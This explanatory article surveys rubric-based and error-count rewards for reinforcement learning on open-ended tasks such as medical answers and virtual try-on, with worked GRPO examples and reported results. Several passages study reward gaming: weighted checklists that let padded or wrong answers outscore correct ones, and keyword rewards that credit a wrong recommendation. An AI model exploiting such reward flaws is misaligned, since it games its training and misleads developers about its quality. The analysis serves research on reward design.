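# Rubrics and error counts as training rewards when no single output is correct

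## Why tasks with many good outputs are hard to reward

Rubrics and error counts are two ways to score a generative model's outputs during training. Developers use them for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as explaining a diagnosis or editing a photograph. A rubric is a checklist of criteria a good output should meet. An error count gives outputs with fewer mistakes a better score. Both produce the numerical score that the training method requires.

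That method is reinforcement learning. Developers use it in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to produce text or images from a large body of examples. The model samples several outputs for a prompt, and each output gets a score, called the reward. An update to the model's parameters then makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with other prompts. A large part of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write an ideal output for the model to copy. The drawback is that the model learns to produce whatever the reward favors, including outputs that it scores highly by mistake.

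The reward for a maths problem is simple. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, under which an output earns 1 if its answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. Code can be checked in a similar way with a set of test cases. These checks can miss flaws, such as bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, but they take little compute and give the same result every time.

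Two doctors could write quite different explanations of a patient's raised liver enzyme, both good, and comparing the texts word by word would not show that both are good. Similarly, there are many good ways to edit a photograph to change a coat from red to green, with slightly different greens and shadows, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison with any one of them would mark down the rest. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research, call this the verification gap, meaning that in open-ended tasks no program can establish whether an output is correct.

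### Judges and reference answers

The usual substitute for a check is a judge, a language model (or a vision-language model, which also takes images) that scores outputs. The simplest method is direct scoring, where the judge gives one overall quality score without a checklist or error count. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used direct scoring as a baseline in medicine and science, with ratings from 1 to 10 rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, did much the same for images. Their prompt defines the score ranges: 0.8 and above is a strong result, 0.5 to 0.8 is mixed quality, 0.2 to 0.5 is poor, and below 0.2 is a failure. The judge also scores five aspects before giving the overall score, but training uses only the overall score.

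A judge does better when it can compare an output with a reference answer, which the developer treats as ideal or nearly so and which typically comes from an expert or a stronger model. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations that scores responses against criteria written by physicians. A model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9%. When the judge also saw a reference answer, the trained model scored 31.7%. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, and a stronger one might benefit less from a reference answer. But the gap of nearly eight points suggests how much performance is lost when no reference answer exists.

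A single overall score can also hide a local fault. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) show this for images of clothing in *Beyond Global Realism*. An image may get the colour right but distort the neckline, or keep the silhouette but lose the logo, so they rate seven features separately from 1 to 5. This only partly solves the problem, because the training method still needs one reward per image. Suppose one image scores 5 on six features and 1 on the logo, and another scores 5 on three features and 4 on the other four. Both average 4.43, though a shop would probably reject the first and accept the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore give more weight to the features the model is currently doing worst on.

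### Virtual try-on and the reference-free setting

Ikezogwo and colleagues made the one direct comparison of rubric rewards with error counting, and they used virtual try-on as the task. A virtual try-on model takes a photograph of a person and an image of a garment, and produces an image of the person wearing it. The face, pose and background should stay the same. Online fashion shops want this so that customers can see clothes on themselves.

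As Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, point out, a real photograph of the same person in the target garment is typically unavailable in actual use. Some research datasets do contain such photographs, and researchers can then measure how close the generated image comes. Others avoid the pairing on purpose: *Style-Instructed Mask-Free Virtual Try On* (2026) matches each person with a garment they were not wearing, so that the test does not flatter a model for exploiting regularities in the pairs. (Papers on try-on often call the garment picture the "reference image". It is an input to the task and has nothing to do with a reference answer.)

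Ikezogwo and colleagues use the term reference-free for tasks that meet three conditions at once:

1. Many valid outputs exist, so no single reference answer captures what a good one looks like.
2. Quality means the absence of errors. An output is good if it follows its inputs and has no observable faults.
3. Errors can be listed and located. They fall into known kinds, and a judge can find them by inspection.

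The argument for counting errors is that when a task has many good outputs, the possible errors form a smaller and more orderly set than the possible good outputs, so it is easier to look for errors. This depends heavily on the claim that quality means the absence of errors, which fits some tasks much better than others.

Virtual try-on is a reasonably good example of a task with many correct outputs, since a dress can drape in several ways and the light can fall differently. The quality of an image depends mostly on the absence of errors. Hirakawa and colleagues collected human ratings using three grades (unnatural, slightly unnatural but acceptable, and natural), and a grade above "natural" seems unnecessary. The errors also fall into recognisable kinds, which Ikezogwo and colleagues sort into garment transfer (sleeve length, neckline, placement), attribute preservation (colour, pattern,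 texture), realism, lighting, and source integrity, which covers unwanted changes to the person or background.

Whether people can reliably see these errors is less certain. Hirakawa and colleagues report agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.286 in the raw data and 0.550 after they removed careless raters and questionnaires with low agreement. Part of that rise comes from the filtering itself, because removing questionnaires with low agreement raises the measured agreement. The raters graded overall naturalness and did not have to point out errors, so these figures are only indirect evidence on whether people can locate them.

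Medical answers are a mixed case. Good answers vary in wording and emphasis, but an expert can often write one that serves as a reference, and Ikezogwo and colleagues give medical question answering as a domain where ideal answers exist. A response can also get every fact right and still fall short because it never mentions an important risk or tells the patient what to do next, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) notes in explaining the benchmark's completeness criteria. An omission could be counted as an error too, but a missing warning has no location in the text, and the judge needs some idea of what should have been there to notice it, which is close to having a reference answer.

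There are many valid ways to write a short story, and Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) say in *Rewarding Creativity* that the notion of a single ground truth is meaningless for creative writing. But a story can follow its outline, keep its characters consistent, contain no grammatical errors, and still bore every reader. The judge that Li and colleagues built looks for originality and emotional engagement as well as coherence, and a story doesn't achieve originality or engagement just by avoiding errors. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, does count predictability and cliché as a fault, but removing the clichés from a dull story would not make it original. Dullness also can't be located on a particular page, as a continuity mistake can.

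Ikezogwo and colleagues suggest testing their method in other reference-free domains, including creative writing, but creative writing does not fit their own definition of such a domain. A good result for error counting on clothing images is also weak evidence that it would work for fiction.

### How a group of scores changes the model

Most of the work in this area trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Earlier methods trained a second large model to predict how much reward to expect, so that the update could reinforce outputs that beat the expectation. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. The advantage of output *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

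$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of outputs in the group, which is 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 for Gunjal and colleagues, and 12 for Ikezogwo and colleagues. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The same advantage applies to every token of a text output or, in image generation, to every step in turning noise into a picture. A limit on the size of each update keeps one lucky sample from changing the model too much.

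Suppose a judge scores four try-on images at 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30. The mean is 0.6625 and the standard deviation is about 0.216. The last column of the table gives what the advantages would have been if the judge had mixed up images B and D.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Advantage with B and D swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | +0.1875 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| B | 0.80 | +0.1375 | +0.64 | −1.68 |
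| C | 0.70 | +0.0375 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| D | 0.30 | −0.3625 | −1.68 | +0.64 |

(These figures divide the squared deviations by four. Software that divides by three gives +0.75, +0.55, +0.15 and −1.45, with the same signs and order.)

Only score differences within the group matter. The advantages would stay the same if the judge subtracted 0.2 from every score or halved every score. This helps because absolute scores are hard to keep consistent. Hirakawa and colleagues observe that human ratings of try-on images can vary widely on an absolute scale, while preferences between two images of the same person and garment are often steadier. But a group is useless when every output gets the same score, because there is nothing to compare. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) handles this in maths by keeping only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

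The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it magnifies small differences when the rewards are close together. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 become advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference of 0.01 pushes the model nearly as hard as the large gap between D and the rest did in the table. The model trains on that difference even if it is only noise in the judge's scoring.

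A wrong ordering is worse. In the swapped column, training discourages a good image and encourages a bad one, and no later rescaling that preserves the order can fix this. The harm depends on which images are swapped. If the judge had swapped A and B instead, both would still have positive advantages and the update would be only slightly off.

Ikezogwo and colleagues show a real example of this failure in a group of eight images. The garment was a sheer brown dress with long sleeves, and a judge had to list the errors in each image. It listed none for an image that lacked the sleeves, so that image scored a perfect 1.0. An image with the sleeves scored 0.874 because of two smaller faults, and another that the researchers considered among the best of the eight scored 0.308 and got a negative advantage.

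One group is little evidence of how often judges make mistakes, but other measurements suggest that mistakes are common. Zhang and colleagues asked several models whether each garment feature in a try-on image was well preserved, and compared their verdicts with a majority vote of five experts. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5.5 reached 74.2%, Gemini 3.1 reached 75.9%, and a specialised judge they trained reached 76.6%. A judge that Li and colleagues trained agreed 68% of the time with professional screenwriters about which of two stories was better. Training can tolerate some mistakes because random ones partly cancel over many groups, but mistakes that are always in the same direction do not.

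### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers often call a reward stable, and the word covers three properties that can come apart.

One is repeatability, meaning the judge gives similar scores to similar outputs, and the same score to the same output on another day. GRPO needs this because it magnifies small differences in score. But repeatability alone isn't enough, because a judge that gave every image 0.7 would be perfectly repeatable and every advantage would be zero.

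People also call a run stable when its reward does not collapse during training. Li and colleagues use this sense when they describe standard reinforcement learning on stories as prone to collapse. Ikezogwo and colleagues saw something similar in a run with rubric rewards, where the reward peaked at around step 40 and ended well below its starting level. A reward that does not collapse is reassuring only to the extent that the judge is right, because the reward is the judge's own score.

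Developers want quality to hold up under a measurement that training did not use. In the same experiments, the smoothed reward for a version of error counting rose steadily over 60 steps. A larger judge from the same model family separately counted the errors in the resulting images, weighting serious ones more heavily. That count reached its low of 4.80 at step 40, then rose slightly while the reward was still climbing.

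## Turning a reference answer into a rubric and a reward

A judge scores better when it can see a reference answer, but it doesn't have to see the answer itself. In Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), Gunjal and colleagues use the reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt before training starts, and the judge then works from the rubric alone. Chen and colleagues note that the idea comes from education. As in an exam marking scheme, someone who knows the subject writes down what a good answer contains, so that a marker who knows less can grade it.

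### Writing the rubric

A strong language model writes the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o. The model receives a question and its reference answer and must write 7 to 20 criteria, with more for complicated questions. Each criterion is a single sentence that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. For example, "Identifies a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test" is acceptable, but "Recommends the right scan" is not, because the marker would have to know which scan is right.

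Every criterion carries one of four labels:

- **Essential**: a critical fact or safety check, without which the response is invalid.
- **Important**: key reasoning, completeness or clarity.
- **Optional**: helpful style or extra depth.
- **Pitfall**: a mistake or omission that is common for this particular question.

The model also proposes a number for each criterion, from 1 to 5 for the first three labels and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. But Gunjal and colleagues gave every criterion with the same label the same weight in the weighted sum used for training. In the first version of their paper, these weights were 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.8 for Pitfall.

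The instructions specify wording such as "Does not mention..." for pitfalls, which with a positive weight would reward a response for leaving something out. Gunjal and colleagues therefore phrase pitfalls positively for scoring ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

The instructions also describe the reference answer as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, so the rubric can include points that the reference answer lacks. But most of the rubric's content will still come from the reference answer, along with any errors. If the reference answer recommends an outdated drug, the rubric will probably reward recommending it. This is a concern here because Gunjal and colleagues took the reference answers from existing question datasets and did not commission them from doctors.

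They produced rubrics for 20,166 medical questions and 20,625 science questions. About half of the medical questions are on diagnosis. The average rubric has 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum of seven. In medicine, about 31% of the criteria are Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfall.

### Two ways to get one number

During training, the judge compares each sampled response with the rubric. GRPO needs one reward per response, and Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways to produce it.

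In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *k* is the number of criteria, *w* is a criterion's weight, and *c* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The division makes no difference within a GRPO group because every response has the same divisor.

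In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. It is instructed to consider the criteria together and to give lower ratings to responses that violate several of them. The judge weighs each failure without a formula.

An example shows how much can depend on this choice. The instructions for writing medical rubrics contain sample criteria for a multiple-choice question about detecting a stone in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder. The correct choice is (B), a non-contrast helical CT scan. The table below combines seven of these samples into a rubric and applies it to three invented responses:

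- The rambling response opens with "The final answer is (B)", names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive test, and then spends four paragraphs on diet.
- The terse response names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive test in one sentence and never gives a letter.
- The wrong response explains briefly that CT needs no contrast dye and finds stones of varying sizes and compositions. It then concludes that ultrasound is more sensitive and chooses (A).

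| Criterion | Label | Weight | Rambling | Terse | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive test | Essential | 1.0 | met | met | – |
| Mentions that the CT needs no contrast | Essential | 1.0 | met | met | met |
| Explains that it detects stones of varying sizes and compositions | Important | 0.7 | – | – | met |
| Gives the explanation before the final answer | Important | 0.7 | – | – | met |
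| States "The final answer is (B)" | Optional | 0.3 | met | – | – |
| Stays concise | Optional | 0.3 | – | met | met |
| Avoids the pitfall of not identifying (B) | Pitfall | 0.8 | met | – | – |
| **Weight met, out of 4.8** | | | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| **Reward** | | | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| **Reward if all weights were equal** | | | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With equal weights, the rambling response and the wrong response would tie at four criteria each. The label weights break the tie in favor of the rambling response. Even with these weights, the terse response, which recommends the right scan, scores below the response that recommends the wrong one.

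If these three responses formed a GRPO group, the advantages would be +1.22 for the rambling response, −1.22 for the terse one and 0 for the wrong one. Training would discourage the terse response even though it is correct, and would not discourage the wrong one. A judge that considered the whole rubric together might rate the three responses 8, 7 and 2, since choosing the wrong scan defeats the purpose of the answer. Both correct responses would then have positive advantages.

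### What the experiments found

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, for 300 steps in each domain, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench prompts and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. These are the scores from the first version of the paper, in percent. The ± figures are standard deviations over four runs of the test:

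| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 24.9 | 34.1 ± 1.0 |
| Scoring against the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 ± 3.5 |
| One generic rubric, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 ± 3.7 |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 ± 5.0 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 ± 2.0 |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 ± 4.1 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 ± 1.9 |

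The best rubric variant on each test beat direct scoring by a relative 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA-Diamond, but it was a different variant each time. In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Gunjal and colleagues instead report gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. If direct scoring still gets about 34% on GPQA-Diamond, a 7% gain is only about 2.4 percentage points. Several of the standard deviations in the table are larger than that, so the GPQA-Diamond result is weak evidence that rubrics help.

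The medical gain is much larger, but HealthBench is graded with checklists, and training a model to satisfy a different set of checklists prepares it for that benchmark. GPQA-Diamond doesn't use checklists, and the advantage there is small.

Turning the reference answer into a rubric gained almost nothing over showing it to the judge, with the best rubric variant scoring 31.9% on HealthBench against 31.6%. The gap was wider in the experiment described earlier, which trained on HealthBench's own prompts. There, scoring against the reference answer reached 31.7%, while rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers reached 35.9% and rubrics written by people reached 34.8%. Rubrics written without a reference answer reached only 32.0%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the reference answer. Training the model to copy the expert answers directly reached 20.4%.

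Rubrics also have to be specific to the prompt. The generic rubric required every response to be factually correct, cover all essential parts of the question, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. The resulting model scored 24.7%, slightly below direct scoring. This is not very surprising, because a criterion requiring factual correctness doesn't help a judge that doesn't know the right scan for a ureteric stone. Four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria also allow only five possible rewards, so a group of 16 responses will contain many ties. Ties can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gunjal and colleagues found that generic rubrics also did worse under implicit aggregation, scoring 29.0% compared with 37.2% for specific ones.

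### Why one overall score beat a weighted sum

Implicit aggregation scored higher in every matched comparison in the table. On HealthBench, the difference was about 2 points with GPT-4o's rubrics and 5.5 with o3-mini's. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's ability to balance the criteria differently for each prompt, which fixed weights can't do. In Scale AI's plain-language account of the work, they conclude more broadly that a capable judge's sense of nuance is worth more than a simple formula.

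This is plausible, but it could mean either that the weights were badly chosen or that adding up criteria is a mistake whatever the weights. A later experiment supports the second reading. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, changing how verdicts were converted into a reward but keeping the wording of the criteria fixed. It tested the models on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly.

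The untrained model scored 54.1 on these criteria. Training with a weighted sum lowered the score to 26.0, or 25.3 with different weights. Training with one overall score from the judge for the same checklist lowered it less, to 36.7. The ordinary HealthBench score rose under both methods, from 26.6 to 32.1 with the weighted sum and to 34.9 with the overall score. So a gain on HealthBench like the one Gunjal and colleagues report can coexist with worse medical decisions, and they did not test their own models on these criteria.

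The researchers attribute the fall to compensation, which also helped the wrong response in the ureteric stone example. When scores are summed, points from easier criteria can make up for missing the key decision. The researchers checked this before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Training on this reward therefore encourages a model to add items much more than to get the recommendation right.

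The pattern was less clear in science, where the overall score recovered at most 3.2 of the roughly 11 points that the weighted sum had lost. Many science criteria require a particular derivation, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the weak recovery to the load on a judge that must check a whole list of these at once.

In a weighted sum, a criterion's influence depends on both its assigned weight and how well the judge can tell when a response meets it, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They call the second factor reward gain, the average score the judge gives when the criterion is truly met minus the average when it is not. Suppose a judge passes 95% of responses that state "The final answer is (B)" and 5% of those that don't. The gain is 0.90. For a harder criterion, such as whether the reasoning is clinically sound,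 the judge might pass 70% of responses that meet it and 40% of those that don't, for a gain of 0.30. If the easy criterion is Optional (weight 0.3) and the hard one Essential (weight 1.0), their effective weights are 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27 and 1.0 × 0.30 = 0.30, so the two count almost equally even though the Essential criterion's assigned weight is more than three times as large.

Fan and colleagues tried rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, but this made the rankings worse, even though they had the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. On one dataset, the share of groups that a Mistral-7B judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better.

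Other researchers keep the separate verdicts but combine them differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any Essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. Under this rule, the wrong response about the ureteric stone would get 0, and both correct ones would have positive advantages. But on a hard prompt, every response may fail an Essential criterion and get 0, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a less drastic approach. It maps how the criteria depend on one another and adjusts their scores accordingly. For example, praise for CT's ability to find stones might count for little in a response that recommends ultrasound.

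*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from exam statistics to treat the pattern of passed and failed criteria as evidence about a single underlying quality. The method's average criterion score was 1.7 points higher than standard GRPO's. It assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, which seems reasonable for medical facts but less so for a mixture of accuracy and brevity.

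Yazdani and colleagues also discuss how many requests to the judge grading requires. If every criterion needs its own request, a rubric with 7.5 criteria and 16 responses needs 120 requests per prompt, while one overall score per response needs 16. But when an overall score is wrong, developers have no list of verdicts to show which criterion the judge misread.

### Why small judges gained from rubrics

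RaR is appealing partly because it needs a large model only once per prompt, to write the rubric. A smaller model can then judge the many responses that training produces. For example, the rubric writer needs the medical knowledge that non-contrast helical CT is the most sensitive scan for a ureteric stone, but the judge only has to read carefully enough to check whether a response names it, which small models do fairly well.

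Gunjal and colleagues tested this with pairs of medical answers. Each pair contained an ideal answer vetted by clinicians and a copy that o3 had deliberately made worse, for instance by removing a safety warning or adding an outdated claim. Judges ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, along with o3-mini, rated both answers. The rubric helped judges of every size rate the better answer higher, and it helped the smallest judges most. The test probably overstates the benefit of rubrics somewhat, because a rubric written from an ideal answer is likely to list what o3 removed.

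The evidence from training is thinner. These are HealthBench scores for models trained with different judges:

| Judge | Direct scoring | Implicit rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The smallest Qwen judge gained the most, but the next size up gained almost nothing. Gunjal and colleagues also take the results as a sign that rubrics make the choice of judge matter less, but the range of scores is only slightly smaller with rubrics (2.9 points against 3.4). Showing that the 7B result is more than luck would take repeated training runs.

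### Matching keywords from the reference answer

A reference answer can also produce a reward without any judge during training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, call their method RLVRR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. Before training, a language model lists the key points that an answer must address and picks out short keywords for each from the reference answer. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference text. Simple pattern matching then finds them in each sampled response, and the content reward is:

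$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword sequence}}$$

*M* is the number of key points. The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference answer has "CT", "contrast" and "stones" in that order, and a response has "contrast", "CT" and "stones". Two keywords match in order, so the response scores 2/3 for that key point. Repeating keywords doesn't help, because it lengthens the response's sequence, which lowers the fraction. Jiang and colleagues use three reference answers per prompt and take the best match for each key point.

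For a separate style reward, the language model writes short Python programs that check measurable features of the reference answer, such as its length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Jiang and colleagues compared RLVRR with a rubric reward modelled on RaR, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Averaged over five tests of general instruction-following, RLVRR scored 31.1 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 39.8 with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the rubric reward scored 28.3 and 37.2. Rewarding plain word overlap with the reference answer, measured by BLEU, gave only 23.8 and 31.6, so choosing the right words to match makes a large difference. RLVRR had a smaller lead over ordinary training on example answers, which scored 30.5 and 38.5 with ten times as many examples.

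The main attraction of RLVRR is that its reward takes little computation, adding only 0.71% to the amount needed for training with random rewards. Its main weakness is that it checks whether keywords appear, not what the response says about them. The wrong response in the ureteric stone example mentions CT, contrast and stones in the right order, so it would get full marks for that key point even though it recommends ultrasound. A correct response that used "computed tomography" would lose credit if the reference answers all used "CT".

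## Writing rubrics when there is no reference answer

RaR and RLVRR both start from a reference answer. A developer who doesn't have one can ask a model to write the rubric from the prompt alone, or can treat one good output as the reference even though many others would have served as well. Ikezogwo and colleagues argue that the first approach tends to produce criteria that are too generic, and that the second produces criteria that are too specific.

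*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rubric with criteria that are too generic. The prompt asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs, and a model wrote the rubric without seeing any answer. Two of the criteria are "Maintain a consistent tone" and "Remain cohesive and focused". Almost any competent description meets both, so in a GRPO group they would add the same amount to every score and have no effect on the advantages.

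But the same rubric also requires fewer than two paragraphs, and this criterion decided the comparison because one of the two answers broke the limit. So some criteria can still be specific without a reference. Liu and colleagues separate hard rules, which the prompt states outright, from principles, which describe what else makes an answer good. A model can copy the hard rules from the prompt but needs another source for the principles. Similarly, in virtual try-on, the garment picture shows how long the sleeves should be but not how the fabric should fall on this person.

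A medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues shows the opposite problem. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, the unit of dose) for a full correction. The reference answer warns against correcting so quickly and recommends about 150 mEq. One of the Essential criteria requires a recommendation of "about 150 mEq".

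The number 150 comes from the judgment of whoever wrote the reference answer, not from the formula. A response that recommended a different cautious dose, followed by another blood test, would fail this criterion and lose about 19% of the reward under the label weights. A better criterion would require a partial correction and a warning against giving all 780 mEq at once. This problem is probably harder to avoid with images. A rubric written from one good try-on image might require two soft folds over the left hip, and an equally good image with three folds would fail.

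Developers give rubric writers conflicting instructions about how specific criteria should be. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) prohibits abstract criteria that rely on the grader's own knowledge and requires every detail the grader will need. A baseline prompt in *SibylSense* (2026) requires a rubric with no facts specific to one query, so that the rubric can be reused on similar tasks. The first instruction helps a weak grader but risks excluding valid alternatives, while the second leaves room for those alternatives but gives a weak grader less help.

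### What a missing reference cost in medicine

The experiment that Gunjal and colleagues ran on HealthBench's own prompts, with about 3,500 of them for training, measured this cost. All the rubric rewards used implicit aggregation. Side by side, the scores were:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 23.9% |
| Scoring against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| o3-mini rubrics, written without the reference | 32.0% |
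| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| o3-mini rubrics, written with the reference | 35.9% |

Rubrics that o3-mini wrote without a reference answer beat direct scoring by 8.1 points, about two-thirds of the gain from rubrics it wrote with one. Having the reference added another 3.9 points.

The smaller differences in the table mean little. Gunjal and colleagues give no error margins, and what appears to be the same setup (o3-mini rubrics written with the reference) scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. So the table doesn't show that o3-mini writes better rubrics than physicians. It also doesn't support their claim that even the weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses scoring against the reference answer, since the gap is 0.3 points.

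Gunjal and colleagues also had six models write rubrics without references. Training on GPT-4o's rubrics gave the best score, 34.2%. GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen-72B's both gave 32.7%, o3-mini's 32.4%, Qwen-7B's 31.9% and Qwen-32B's 31.1%. They conclude that more capable models generally write better rubrics, but Qwen-7B's rubrics did slightly better than Qwen-32B's, and most of these gaps are no larger than the noise. All six scores were below the 35.9% from training on rubrics that o3-mini wrote with references.

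The 7B result is surprising because the rubric writer is about the same size as the model being trained, so it probably contributed little medical knowledge that the trained model lacked. Part of the gain may come from training on any checklist at all, since the benchmark is also graded with checklists.

Rubrics without a reference have helped on other text tasks too. Liu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite choose the better of two responses on ten benchmarks. Its average score was 64.9 without rubrics and 71.3 with rubrics that GPT-4.1-mini wrote on the spot. In virtual try-on, however, Ikezogwo and colleagues found that rubrics written without a reference did worse than direct scoring.

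### Comparing better and worse answers

A developer who has no ideal answer may still know which answer in a pair is better. In contrastive rubric writing, the developer gives a language model the prompt, both answers and the preference, and the model writes criteria that explain the difference.

Suppose the better answer to the bicarbonate question recommends a partial correction and the worse one tells the doctor to give all 780 mEq immediately. The model could write the criterion "Warns against giving the full calculated dose at once", which is specific to the question but accepts any sensible starting dose. In this example, comparing the two answers avoids both problems because it identifies a mistake without prescribing an exact answer.

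Liu and colleagues built a large dataset in this way. After a model wrote a rubric, it used the rubric to judge the same pair of answers again, and they discarded the rubric if it led to the wrong choice. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to compare answers using those rubrics. So the method needs pairs of answers to train the rubric writer but not to use it.

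The fine-tuned pair of models averaged 70.1 on the ten benchmarks, while the original Qwen3-8B, prompted to write rubrics and judge with them, averaged 57.7. Liu and colleagues credit contrast and filtering for the 12.4-point gain, but that gain also includes the effect of fine-tuning the judge. The fine-tuned pair scored slightly below the two commercial models, which averaged 71.3 without contrastive training. The method seems most useful for bringing a small model up to the level of a larger one.

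The gains from training on this reward are smaller. Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses instead of GRPO's groups. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 and 22.7 using two other reward models. Its average on two general chat benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 48.6, slightly above the 47.9 it reached with the best other reward model.

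The hidden reference here is the preferred answer and its preference label. This is almost explicit in *QUBRIC*, where the better answer comes from a stronger teacher model and the worse one from the model in training. For their medical and science data, Liu and colleagues sampled answers from several open models and used two existing reward models to rank them. A bias toward long answers in those reward models could therefore become a thoroughness criterion in the rubrics. The filter wouldn't remove that criterion, because it would reproduce the labels. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar filter and should have the same weakness.

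Comparing two answers also can't reveal a requirement that both miss. If neither mentions a drug interaction, the comparison gives the model no reason to write a criterion about it. *QUBRIC* prompts the model to treat content that both answers share as probably essential, which could turn a shared mistake into a requirement. *SibylSense* prompts the model to avoid criteria that both answers meet, which could exclude a basic safety check that later answers might fail.

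Some methods generate the pairs themselves. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) prompts a model for a plausible answer that is worse than a good one in at least one important way, and for criteria that separate two answers instead of naming "a generic quality dimension". *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) starts from a single query and has a model write, edit and compare the answers. This removes the need for human preferences but relies on a model to judge which answer is better.

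*Rubricon* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested how well synthetic rubrics score answers from stronger future models. A model may improve during training until its answers no longer differ in the ways its rubric was written to detect. Some methods address this by revising rubrics as training proceeds.

### Looking up what a good answer needs

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, treat writing a rubric as a research task. They argue that a model working only from memory tends to write criteria about clarity and coherence and to miss the facts that decide whether an answer is right.

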